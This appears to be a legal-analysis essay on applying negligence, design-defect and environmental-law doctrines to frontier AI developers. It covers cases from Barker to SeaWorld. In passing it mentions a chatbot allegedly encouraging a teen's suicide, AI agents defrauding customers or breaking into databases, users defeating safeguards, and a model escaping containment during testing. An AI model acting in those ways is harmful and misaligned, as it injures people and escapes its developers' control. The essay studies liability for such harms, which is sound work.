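Jurors in a negligence case must judge a decision as it looked beforehand, although they know how it turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how well people can do this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood, and told them to require it if the chance of a flood was more than 10%. Other participants read the same facts, learned that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent.

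Only 24% of the people deciding in advance thought the precaution necessary, but 57% of those deciding after a flood found the city negligent. The second group also rated the flood as more likely than the first group did. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference.

Jurors in an AI case won't have the numerical threshold that the flood experiment gave its participants, so their judgments will, if anything, be more open to hindsight bias. A developer's best protection is probably a record, made before release, of the risks its staff considered and why they rejected particular precautions. Such a record won't remove the bias, but it gives the jury evidence from before the accident.

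Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems, also worries about the delay. It imagines a juror deciding whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. By then, it argues, other companies will learn little from the verdict about what to do. Jurors face a milder version of this problem in medical cases, where experts explain what doctors knew at the time. Experts can do the same for AI, though the field changes faster and has fewer settled practices for them to describe.

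In September 2026, Patel and colleagues published a larger study based on Tobia's 2018 survey of what people consider reasonable. They asked 500 people twenty-five questions about legally relevant quantities. Roughly half the people were asked for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They also asked 26 AI models for the reasonable amounts, twenty times per question.

The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they differed in ways that matter to anyone using AI to predict a jury's decision. When asked what share of its profits a car manufacturer should spend on additional safety features, people gave a median answer of 15%, and the models gave a median of 5%. People thought a company already found liable for pollution had a 50% chance of polluting again, while the models' estimate was 30%. The models' answers also varied too little. For example, nearly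 all of them answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat.

A developer that tests its defence on AI "jurors" could therefore underestimate how much safety spending real jurors expect, and how much they will disagree. But the human figures are only a rough guide to verdicts, because the participants spent an average of under seven minutes on the whole survey, heard no evidence and didn't deliberate.

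### Defective designs

Someone hurt by a product can also sue for defective design. The claim is about the product, so the manufacturer can lose even if its engineers were careful.

The leading California case involved a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift. Ray Barker was using one to lift lumber on sloping ground when other workers thought they saw the load tipping and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him. Barker argued that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (arms that steady a machine against the ground). The manufacturer replied that no competing loader with a similar reach had outriggers, and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape.

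In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (Tobriner, 1978), the California Supreme Court threw out a jury's 10 to 2 verdict for the manufacturer of a loader. The trial judge had told jurors that the loader was defective only if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", which the court thought too favourable to manufacturers.

The court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a defect. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-benefit* test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury can consider:

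- how serious the danger is;
- how likely it is;
- whether a safer design was feasible;
- what that design would have cost;
- what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users.

These factors are close to Hand's three variables, but the plaintiff no longer has to prove them. Once Barker showed that the design had caused his injury, the manufacturer had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This shift in the burden of proof could decide a case in which two experts disagree about whether the chance of a disaster was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. If the jury finds them equally convincing, the developer defeats a negligence claim but loses a design-defect claim under *Barker*.

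Tobriner also allowed the jury to use hindsight. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable if the jury, with what it knows now, finds the design unsafe. In California, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that this restriction doesn't apply to strict product liability claims. AI developers update their safeguards often, so a later patch could become important evidence that the earlier version was defective.

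The consumer expectations test won't fit every AI case. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to situations where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage a child's suicide. They have no comparable expectation about how well a model should resist a new way of getting around its safeguards, so a court would probably use the risk-benefit test there.

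Many other states are less favorable to plaintiffs. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law published in 1998, generally requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. New York's highest court took a similar approach in *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983), a case about the guard on a circular saw.

For an AI model, the alternative might be an additional filter on biology questions. This is easier to prove than a safer loader in one respect, because an expert with access to the model could run the same requests with and without the filter and count how many dangerous and legitimate answers it blocks. The plaintiff would first have to get that access, and developers will resist on grounds of secrecy and security.

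### Whether an AI model is a product

All of this depends on a court treating AI as a product rather than a service. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on that question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. She alleged that the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards had contributed to his declining mental health (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025).

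The federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas the chatbot expressed. She also let the negligence claim proceed. According to Fathom, she relied on the allegation that the developers knew the dangers and released the chatbot anyway.

The ruling is well known but has limited weight as precedent. It came from a trial judge predicting Florida law before either side had presented evidence. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) states that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

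Courts have already disagreed about how product liability applies to social media. In 2023, a California state judge rejected strict product liability claims against several platforms over harm to young users but allowed a negligence claim. A month later, a federal judge in the same state, handling similar suits, decided feature by feature which parts of the platforms could count as products. California state courts may soon have to choose an approach for AI, because families and others filed at least nine suits there against OpenAI between August and December 2025. An appellate ruling in one of those suits would be a better guide to California law than *Garcia*.

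Even a favourable answer would leave large gaps. Products liability applies to things that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan points out that it wouldn't cover a model that causes harm while its developer is using it internally, a stolen model, or many models released for free. Frontier laws are particularly concerned with the first two, where an injured person would usually have to rely on negligence.

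### "Unreasonable risk" and "defect" in product-safety statutes

Courts reviewing decisions by federal safety regulators have more directly interpreted words that appear in the frontier bills. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), the government wanted General Motors to warn owners of pickup trucks about wheels that had broken. The company blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle has a "defect" if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, and that normal operation includes abuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The government didn't have to identify the engineering mistake.

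This reasoning would help a state suing over a model that users had manipulated. Developers know that people will try to get around safeguards, so they can't easily argue that forbidding such attempts in the terms of service puts them outside normal use. But the government's method depends on counting failures. A state could count how often attempts to defeat a model's safeguards succeed, though it couldn't count catastrophes.

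In 1977, the same court held that a steering fault in some older Cadillacs posed an "unreasonable risk", although General Motors argued that the part tended to break at low speed. Writing for the federal appeals court in New Orleans in the *Aqua Slide* case, Roney (1978) explained how remote risks like this one can be unreasonable.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission had issued a safety standard for swimming pool slides. Its statute required the standard to be "reasonably necessary" to reduce "an unreasonable risk of injury". The worst danger was that adults sliding headfirst would hit the bottom of the pool and break their necks. The Commission had found no more than 11 cases of paraplegia in six years, with more than 350,000 slides in use. The risk to a user was about 1 in 10 million, lower than an average person's risk of dying from lightning.

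Aqua Slide, which had made 95% of the slides, argued that a risk so small had to be reasonable, but Roney disagreed. Whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on how much reducing it would raise prices, make products less useful and add to manufacturers' expenses. The legislative history gave the example of a sharp knife, whose danger is reasonable because a blunt knife is useless, though the danger of the same blade in a child's cutlery set might not be. Roney wrote that paralysis is so terrible that even this small risk could probably be unreasonable if a standard really reduced it without spoiling the slides.

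The Commission still lost on the provisions that Aqua Slide challenged. It had only an untested theory that its warning signs would prevent injuries, and inadequate evidence that a chain across the ladder would stop children from drowning. It also had not properly considered how the requirements would affect people buying slides. The court set aside the rules on signs, chains and installation instructions but left the construction specifications in place. Wisdom (1978), in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive Corp. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, agreed with the result but thought the majority would mislead the Commission about the evidence it needed for warning signs.

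*Aqua Slide* would give some help to a state enforcing a ban on unreasonable AI risk. Even a tiny chance of catastrophe can be unreasonable if the harm is severe enough and the remedy is cheap and effective, so the state wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. But it would need good evidence that the remedy works. An expert's belief that another round of testing would have made a model safer might be as weak as the Commission's theory about signs. The comparison isn't exact, because the Commission was writing rules for a whole industry, while a state would be suing one company over one model.

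*Aqua Slide* also contains a point that favours the state. Roney reasoned that if consumers understand a risk and choose to take it, their choice may well show that the risk is reasonable. People who buy a slide can make that choice, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would not have made it, because they would never have used the model.

### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should remain the main source of liability for frontier AI. Negligence already covers internal use, theft and careless release, and it lets a court consider the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. He gives the example of a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft just for releasing a model that teaches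 well.

He thinks this would discourage useful releases. Suppose, for example, that a model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits, earn its developer $1 billion, and lead to $2 billion in harm from misuse that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all of that harm would lose $1 billion. Under negligence, the developer wouldn't have to pay for harm that reasonable care couldn't have prevented.

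Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence law has two weaknesses that judges should fix. One is that it mostly protects people against physical injury and property damage. If a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the company. The owner of a database that a model repeatedly broke into might not have one either, if nothing was damaged and the only loss was the money spent investigating. He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. New York's highest court moved in this direction in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), when it let fraud victims sue a bank for negligently supervising the employee who had cheated them.

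The other weakness is that carelessness is hard to prove. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and many independent experts used to work for them and may still own their shares, or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a *malfunction doctrine*. If a plaintiff proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

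Courts already make a similar inference in other cases. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto someone in the street, the jury can infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, because barrels don't usually fall otherwise. The traditional rule applies only to the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because of negligence. This is the main difficulty for AI, because if even the most careful developers can't stop their models from occasionally doing something terrible, the behaviour alone is weak evidence that this developer was careless. A judge would probably accept the inference if competitors' models consistently avoid the failure, and hesitate if they all share it.

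Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. Supporters of strict liability say it isn't. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain highly dangerous even with safeguards. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratories.

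The institute's model bill would apply only to catastrophic harm: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It uses the same training-compute threshold as the state laws. A developer that publishes its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. The high harm threshold removes much of the objection about the coding teacher, because ordinary misuse wouldn't trigger liability. But a developer could still have to pay for a catastrophe that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

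Strict liability would also spare a court from having to decide, as the negligence formula requires, whether the original risk was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. The developer would pay for the disaster either way, so it would have a reason to estimate the risk as accurately as it could and spend $50 million on testing whenever that was worthwhile.

That incentive weakens when the potential loss exceeds what the company could pay. A developer with assets of $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion, even in a $100 billion disaster. To that developer, the $50 million test is worth paying for only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.25 percentage points, five times the reduction that would justify it for society. Negligence has the same problem. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing ruinous claims might take even bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive. He also warns that liability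 of any kind can discourage companies from investigating dangers, because their findings may become evidence against them. He concludes that government also needs to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs.

Some legislators have tried intermediate rules. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable when a model harmed someone who wasn't using it, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligence or an intentional tort. AI Frontiers notes that such a rule could make developers liable even if they had taken considerable care.

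Unless a statute requires it, judges probably won't impose strict liability on frontier developers as a group. They can impose it on "abnormally dangerous" activities. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. But judges rarely add new activities to the list, and they usually won't apply the rule to a dangerous object after it has left the defendant's control. The strongest case for strict liability would involve a model that escaped during internal testing, because the developer would have had sole control of it and the public would not yet have benefited from it. Even then, the plaintiff would be wise to claim negligence as well, because a judge who thinks better containment would have prevented the escape has little reason to create a new category of strict liability.

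## Deciding how much risk is too much and what must be done about it: environmental law

If a state sued a developer over an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, the judge might have to rule before any harm had occurred. Judges in environmental and workplace-safety cases are used to doing this. They have ruled on leaded petrol, factory fumes and mine waste while scientists were still arguing about the danger. Their decisions help show how much proof of an uncertain danger a court wants and which precautions the law then requires.

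### Acting before anyone can prove harm

In the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Scientists agreed that lead is toxic in high doses. They couldn't isolate the harm done by exhaust fumes, because people also swallow lead in food, some children eat flakes of old paint, and scientists couldn't tell where the lead in someone's blood had come from. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA concluded that exhaust lead posed "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years.

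In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers of lead additives argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm, before it could act. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town that comes through unscathed. He also refused to set a minimum probability, reasoning that the worse the harm, the less likely it has to be before the EPA can act. The Hand formula from *Carroll Towing* trades off probability and severity in the same way, but it also counts the cost of the precaution.

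Wright drew on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), in which a company dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Only an unproved medical theory linked swallowing the fibres to cancer. The appeals court in that case still found that the waste endangered health. But because the risk was somewhat remote, it gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering it to stop at once. A court unsure about the danger from an AI model could make a similar compromise, for example by ordering more testing before it considers blocking a release.

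*Ethyl* allowed the EPA to rely on trends, early results and projections from imperfect data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The agency could also consider exhaust lead together with lead from other sources. Wright thought judging exhaust lead alone made as little sense as measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill on someone who has swallowed fourteen. That reasoning would help a state arguing that a model gave an attacker the one step they had not found elsewhere, though each AI statute has its own wording on causation.

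The decision depended heavily on the word "endanger". Another section of the same act covered pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, and Wright read those words as requiring actual harm. Congress endorsed his approach in 1977 by rewriting the fuel clause to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public.

### A risk large enough to count

The U.S. Supreme Court demanded more in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had very little evidence of how 10 parts per million affected workers. Instead, it applied a general policy for substances that cause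 cancer. Unless industry proved that some level was safe, OSHA assumed that none was and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

OSHA estimated that employers would have had to spend about $266 million on equipment to reduce benzene exposure for only 35,000 workers. In the part of the refining industry that produced benzene, equipment and first-year costs would have come to about $82,000 per worker.

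The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, since few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that benzene posed a "significant risk" at the existing limit before tightening it, although the definition doesn't contain that phrase.

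Stevens gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well think the risk significant. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, though it didn't have to calculate the exact probability or reach scientific certainty.

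Only three other justices joined Stevens's opinion, one of them in part. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to OSHA. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, developers could raise the same objection, but they would probably lose. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept its lenient test for such delegations, which requires only that Congress give the agency an intelligible principle to follow.

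OSHA might have won with an estimate of its own. An industry witness had calculated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or 1 worker in 2,000, which is half the 1-in-1,000 risk that Stevens gave as an example of one a reasonable person might take seriously. In 1987 OSHA again adopted the limit the Court had rejected, this time with risk estimates. Its tighter asbestos limit survived the significant-risk test, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the 1988 decision, *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock*. For that rule, OSHA had estimated that the old limit would cause 64 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life.

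An agency needs less evidence to require monitoring than to impose a limit. Stevens noted that OSHA could order air and medical tests even where exposure was below the limit, and use the results to check whether the limit was right. According to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of significant risk in cottonseed mills to justify lower dust limits, but the medical experts unanimously recommended health checks, partly to collect the missing evidence. By the same logic, the incident reports and risk assessments that the enacted AI laws require are easier to justify than a ban on releasing a model.

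In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit turned these ideas into a procedure. The case concerned vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer and has no known safe level. The Clean Air Act required an "ample margin of safety". The NRDC argued that this meant the EPA had to ban all emissions, while the EPA argued that it could just require the best available control technology. At the hearing, the EPA's lawyer said that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the agency could set the limit at 99 when going lower would cost far too much.

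The court rejected both positions. It told the EPA to decide first what level of risk was acceptable, looking only at health, and then to add a margin for uncertainty. In setting that margin, the EPA could consider cost and technology. In 1989 the EPA responded that the highest acceptable lifetime cancer risk for the most exposed person would ordinarily be about 1 in 10,000.

A developer could easily repeat the EPA's mistake by promising in its framework to keep catastrophic risk "acceptable", then installing the best filters on the market and releasing the model without estimating the risk that remains. Even though it did what was technically possible, the developer would not have shown that the remaining risk was acceptable.

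### Proving the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened

A court enforcing a ban on unreasonable AI risk probably wouldn't wait for a catastrophe. Even in the Benzene case, Stevens said his test would not force OSHA to wait for deaths. But the state would need evidence about the particular model. It would repeat OSHA's error if its expert testified that highly capable AI is dangerous in general and that developers must therefore prove their models safe. Better evidence would be a test in which beginners got much further towards making a pathogen with the model than without it. The developer's own written estimate of the risk would be better still.

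The state would have to prove that an unreasonable risk more likely than not existed, but not that the catastrophe was more likely than not to happen. A cardiologist can be almost certain that a patient has a 1 in 50 chance of a heart attack this year, and a court could be equally confident about a small chance of disaster.

Developers will want to state that chance per question put to the model, and the state will want to state it per year of operation. A tiny risk per use can add up. Americans drink something like a billion glasses of water a day, so at Stevens's one-in-a-billion risk of death per drink, chlorinated water would kill about one person every day.

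Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example is also a poor fit for catastrophes, because it measures risk to each individual. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million Americans. The average American's chance of dying in such an attack is about 1 in 340,000 a year, or 1 in 7,500 over 45 years. That is well below Stevens's figure, but the expected toll is still 1,000 deaths a year. A judge should follow *Ethyl* and consider the severity of the whole event, especially since the AI statutes define catastrophe by total casualties or damage.

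The comparison with these cases is weakest when it comes to evidence. In *Ethyl*, the EPA had published three assessments of lead's effects on health and taken comments from industry, and the judges asked only whether its conclusion had a rational basis. Under SB 53, no agency decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. The state would have to build its case from hired experts and the developer's internal documents, and the judge would not have to defer to the state's interpretation of that evidence.

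Courts also have stricter rules on expert evidence than agencies do. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental implant company's expert projected that it would have become a world leader, and the California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony as speculative. Developers will cite *Sargon* against any expert who puts a figure on the chance of an AI catastrophe. A state attorney general will therefore probably need stronger evidence than the EPA had against lead. New York's AI office could help supply that evidence by publishing its own assessments, and so could Illinois's auditors, although their main job is to check compliance.

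### When cost counts

The Supreme Court has read similar-sounding environmental clauses in opposite ways on cost. *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned a section of the Clean Air Act requiring national air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Industry groups wanted the EPA to consider the cost of these limits. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that the text did not allow this. Congress had mentioned cost explicitly in other parts of the act, and he thought it would not have used vague words about health to let the EPA consider so important a factor.

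Fourteen years later, in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), Scalia wrote for a majority that required the EPA to consider cost. The agency could regulate power plants' emissions of mercury and other hazardous pollutants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and it made that finding without considering cost. It later estimated that compliance would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits it could quantify from reducing those pollutants were worth $4 million to $6 million. Other benefits, mainly from less soot, raised the total to at least $37 billion. Scalia held that the EPA could not call regulation "appropriate" without considering its cost. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for four justices, replied that the EPA had considered cost later, when it set the emissions limits.

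"Unreasonable risk" is closer to "appropriate" than to "requisite to protect the public health". The most detailed decision on the phrase is the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), from the federal appeals court in New Orleans. The EPA had spent ten years preparing a ban on nearly all uses of asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which allowed it to act against chemicals that present "an unreasonable risk of injury". The court ruled that deciding whether a risk was unreasonable meant weighing the severity and likelihood of injury against the burden of regulation, as in a tort case. It then used the EPA's own figures for thirteen years of benefits:

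| Banned product | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Asbestos shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Asbestos coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Asbestos paper | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same period, more than twice as many as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The EPA replied that its count left out lives saved after 2000. The Fifth Circuit accepted that benefits an agency can't quantify may decide a close case, but it wouldn't let the EPA choose a short period and then use the uncounted lives to justify any cost.

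The court threw out most of the asbestos ban, partly because the EPA had ignored the dangers of the substitutes. Plastic pipe involved a chemical that causes cancer, and some evidence suggested that cars designed for asbestos brakes would stop less reliably without them. The statute also required the "least burdensome" adequate restriction, and the EPA hadn't calculated what milder measures would achieve.

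The EPA never again tried to use the old statute to prohibit a chemical already on the market (Rothschild 2024, *Harvard Environmental Law Review*). Some agency staff and environmental groups blamed the requirement to balance costs and benefits. Congress rewrote the statute in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome". The EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", and it considers cost only when choosing the restriction. In 2024 the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

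The rewrite shows drafters of AI laws that "unreasonable risk" can exclude cost if the legislature says so clearly. Without such a clause, courts will almost certainly consider cost. The Supreme Court has said, in a footnote that the Fifth Circuit quoted, that statutes using the phrase require "a generalized balancing of costs and benefits". The ban in New York's original RAISE Act had no clause excluding cost, so a developer could have defended a risky release by showing that the available precautions were very expensive. The enacted laws instead refer to a "foreseeable and material risk". Whether a risk is material depends on its size, so a developer shouldn't be able to leave a material risk out of a required assessment because reducing it would cost too much.

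For a catastrophe, the calculation depends mostly on which scenario the court accepts. Suppose a delay of several months would cost a developer $5 billion and reduce the chance of an attack by one percentage point. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, the delay saves an expected 100 lives at $50 million each, a cost per life similar to that of the asbestos pipe ban. If it would kill a million, the cost falls to $500,000 per life, and refusing to delay looks reckless. A state that simply called the harm too large to calculate would be relying on unquantified benefits in the way the Fifth Circuit rejected.

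Developers will also borrow the argument about substitutes, saying that if a company had held back its model, attackers would have used a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. That argument is strong if such a model was already available and equally capable, but much weaker for the company with the most capable model, because attackers would have had no equal substitute.

In *Food & Water Watch v. EPA* (2024), a federal judge decided whether a risk was unreasonable without relying on the agency's conclusion. The amended chemicals statute lets citizens ask the EPA to regulate a substance and, if it refuses, have a federal court consider the question afresh. Campaigners used this procedure against fluoride in drinking water. After hearing experts from both sides, Judge Edward Chen found an unreasonable risk that fluoride at the usual American level lowers children's IQ, but stressed that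 he wasn't finding with certainty that it does.

Chen relied on a safety factor that the EPA normally used, which limits people's exposure to a tenth of the level known to be hazardous. Even if fluoride became harmful only at 4 milligrams per litre, the safe level would be 0.4, and American cities were adding fluoride up to 0.7. The government appealed, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the method would suit an AI case. A judge without an agency's findings could hold a developer to its own safety margin, if the developer had one. Finding the equivalent of the 4 milligrams would be harder, because researchers had studied children exposed to different amounts of fluoride and can't make a similar comparison for AI catastrophes.

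### What "feasible" and "best" require

Once a court finds the risk too high, it has to decide what the defendant should have done. The strictest common word is "feasible". Federal law requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the cotton industry challenged limits on dust that causes a disabling lung disease, arguing that OSHA had to show that the benefits justified the cost. The Supreme Court disagreed. It read "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. An expensive precaution was feasible if the industry as a whole could adopt it and survive.

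A feasibility standard can require much more than negligence law does. Suppose a $50 million test would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.001 percentage points. The test would save only $1 million in expected losses, so a developer that skipped it wouldn't be negligent under the Hand formula. If a statute required all feasible testing and the risk was significant, the same developer would probably have to run the test, because the largest companies can easily afford it. A drafter who wants courts to weigh cost against benefit should avoid "feasible", and so should a developer writing its own framework.

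"Best technology available" has turned out to be a more flexible standard, though it sounds stricter. Power plants kill billions of fish and other aquatic life when they draw in cooling water, and the Clean Water Act requires the "best technology available for minimizing" the damage. The EPA declined to make existing plants install closed systems that reuse their water. Those systems could have prevented up to 98% of the deaths but would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the rules it chose. In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the Supreme Court let the EPA compare costs with benefits. Justice Scalia reasoned that the "best" technology can be the most efficient one, and that minimizing harm doesn't always mean reducing it as far as possible.

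*Entergy* is weaker support for developers than it looks. The Court held only that the EPA's reading was reasonable and deferred to it, a practice the Court abandoned in 2024. If a developer's framework promises the "best available safeguards", a state judge will have no agency reading to defer to, and could reasonably conclude that customers and regulators would take "best" to mean most protective.

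### The workplace general duty clause

OSHA can't write a specific rule for every danger, so Congress also gave employers a general duty to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring employees or are likely to do so. This clause is one of the closest federal equivalents to a broad duty of care for AI, and courts have applied it for over fifty years.

The leading case is *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973). A foreman at a building site was riding on the running board of a loader when its engine stalled and it swerved off a ramp, crushing him. The company had a policy against such rides, and the government said the company should have done more to enforce it. The appeals court agreed that riding on the loader was a hazard but cancelled the penalty, because the government hadn't specified what else the company should have done or shown that it would have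 worked. The court also held that the word "free" didn't make employers liable for every accident, because Congress had intended a duty they could fulfil.

Courts now use a four-part test based on that reasoning. The government must prove that:

1. a condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard to employees;
2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did so;
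4. a feasible measure would have eliminated the hazard or materially reduced it.

The third part doesn't require a high probability of an accident. *National Realty* suggested that a hazard could qualify unless it would seriously hurt someone only through a freakish combination of circumstances.

The best-known modern use of the test followed the death of Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Orlando. In February 2010 she was lying on a platform just below the water's surface during a show when Tilikum, a killer whale, pulled her into the pool and killed her. No OSHA rule covered work with killer whales, so the agency cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause, which requires "feasible measures to prevent or minimize recognized, serious hazards" (OSHA 2012). The agency wanted barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales.

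In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), two of three D.C. Circuit judges rejected SeaWorld's argument that its training programme already controlled the danger, and upheld the citation and a $7,000 fine. They relied heavily on SeaWorld's own records. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and SeaWorld had special rules for him. Its incident reports showed other whales biting trainers, pulling them into the water and ignoring emergency signals, often without the warning behaviour staff had learned to watch for. The company had also kept people further from Tilikum after Brancheau's death, which made it hard to argue that doing the same with the other whales was impractical.

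*SeaWorld Loses Appeal in Trainer's Death* (2014), a report in the trade magazine Risk & Insurance, quotes the court as saying that the "unusual nature of the hazard" did not release SeaWorld from its duty. SeaWorld complained that it had no fair notice of the required precautions. The court answered that the company could have foreseen them because it had taken similar measures after earlier incidents.

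Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. He thought close contact with whales was part of the show, and warned that the majority's reasoning would let OSHA forbid tackling in American football or speeding in motor racing. The majority replied that the show could continue with barriers. It distinguished an earlier case in which the government had defined the hazard as the mere "possibility" that a dangerous gas would build up, which the company could have eliminated only by closing its plant. In July 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt much of Kavanaugh's view by excluding dangers that are inseparable from an entertainer's or athlete's work.

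A court deciding which safeguards an AI developer should have used will probably follow the general pattern of these cases. The state should therefore name a specific measure, show that the developer could have taken it, and produce evidence that it would have materially reduced the risk. It should also define the danger narrowly, for example as agents reaching the internet from a test environment, because if the danger is simply that a model might misbehave, the only remedy is not to build models. Internal incident reports will be the most valuable evidence of what the developer knew. A developer that isolated one model after alarming test results will struggle to explain why it gave another model with similar results free access to its network.

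Misuse by outsiders is harder to fit into this pattern. The D.C. Circuit emphasised that SeaWorld controlled its trainers' contact with the whales, and contrasted SeaWorld with a landlord that couldn't prevent tenants' violence against its staff. A developer has SeaWorld's kind of control over its own agents and test environments. It has less control over a customer determined to misuse a model, though more than the landlord had, because it can refuse requests, monitor accounts and cut off access. If it publishes the model's weights, it gives up most of that control, and the court would have to focus on the decision to publish. The clause also protects only employees, so none of these cases required a court to consider harm to millions of strangers.

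### Requiring a result without naming the steps

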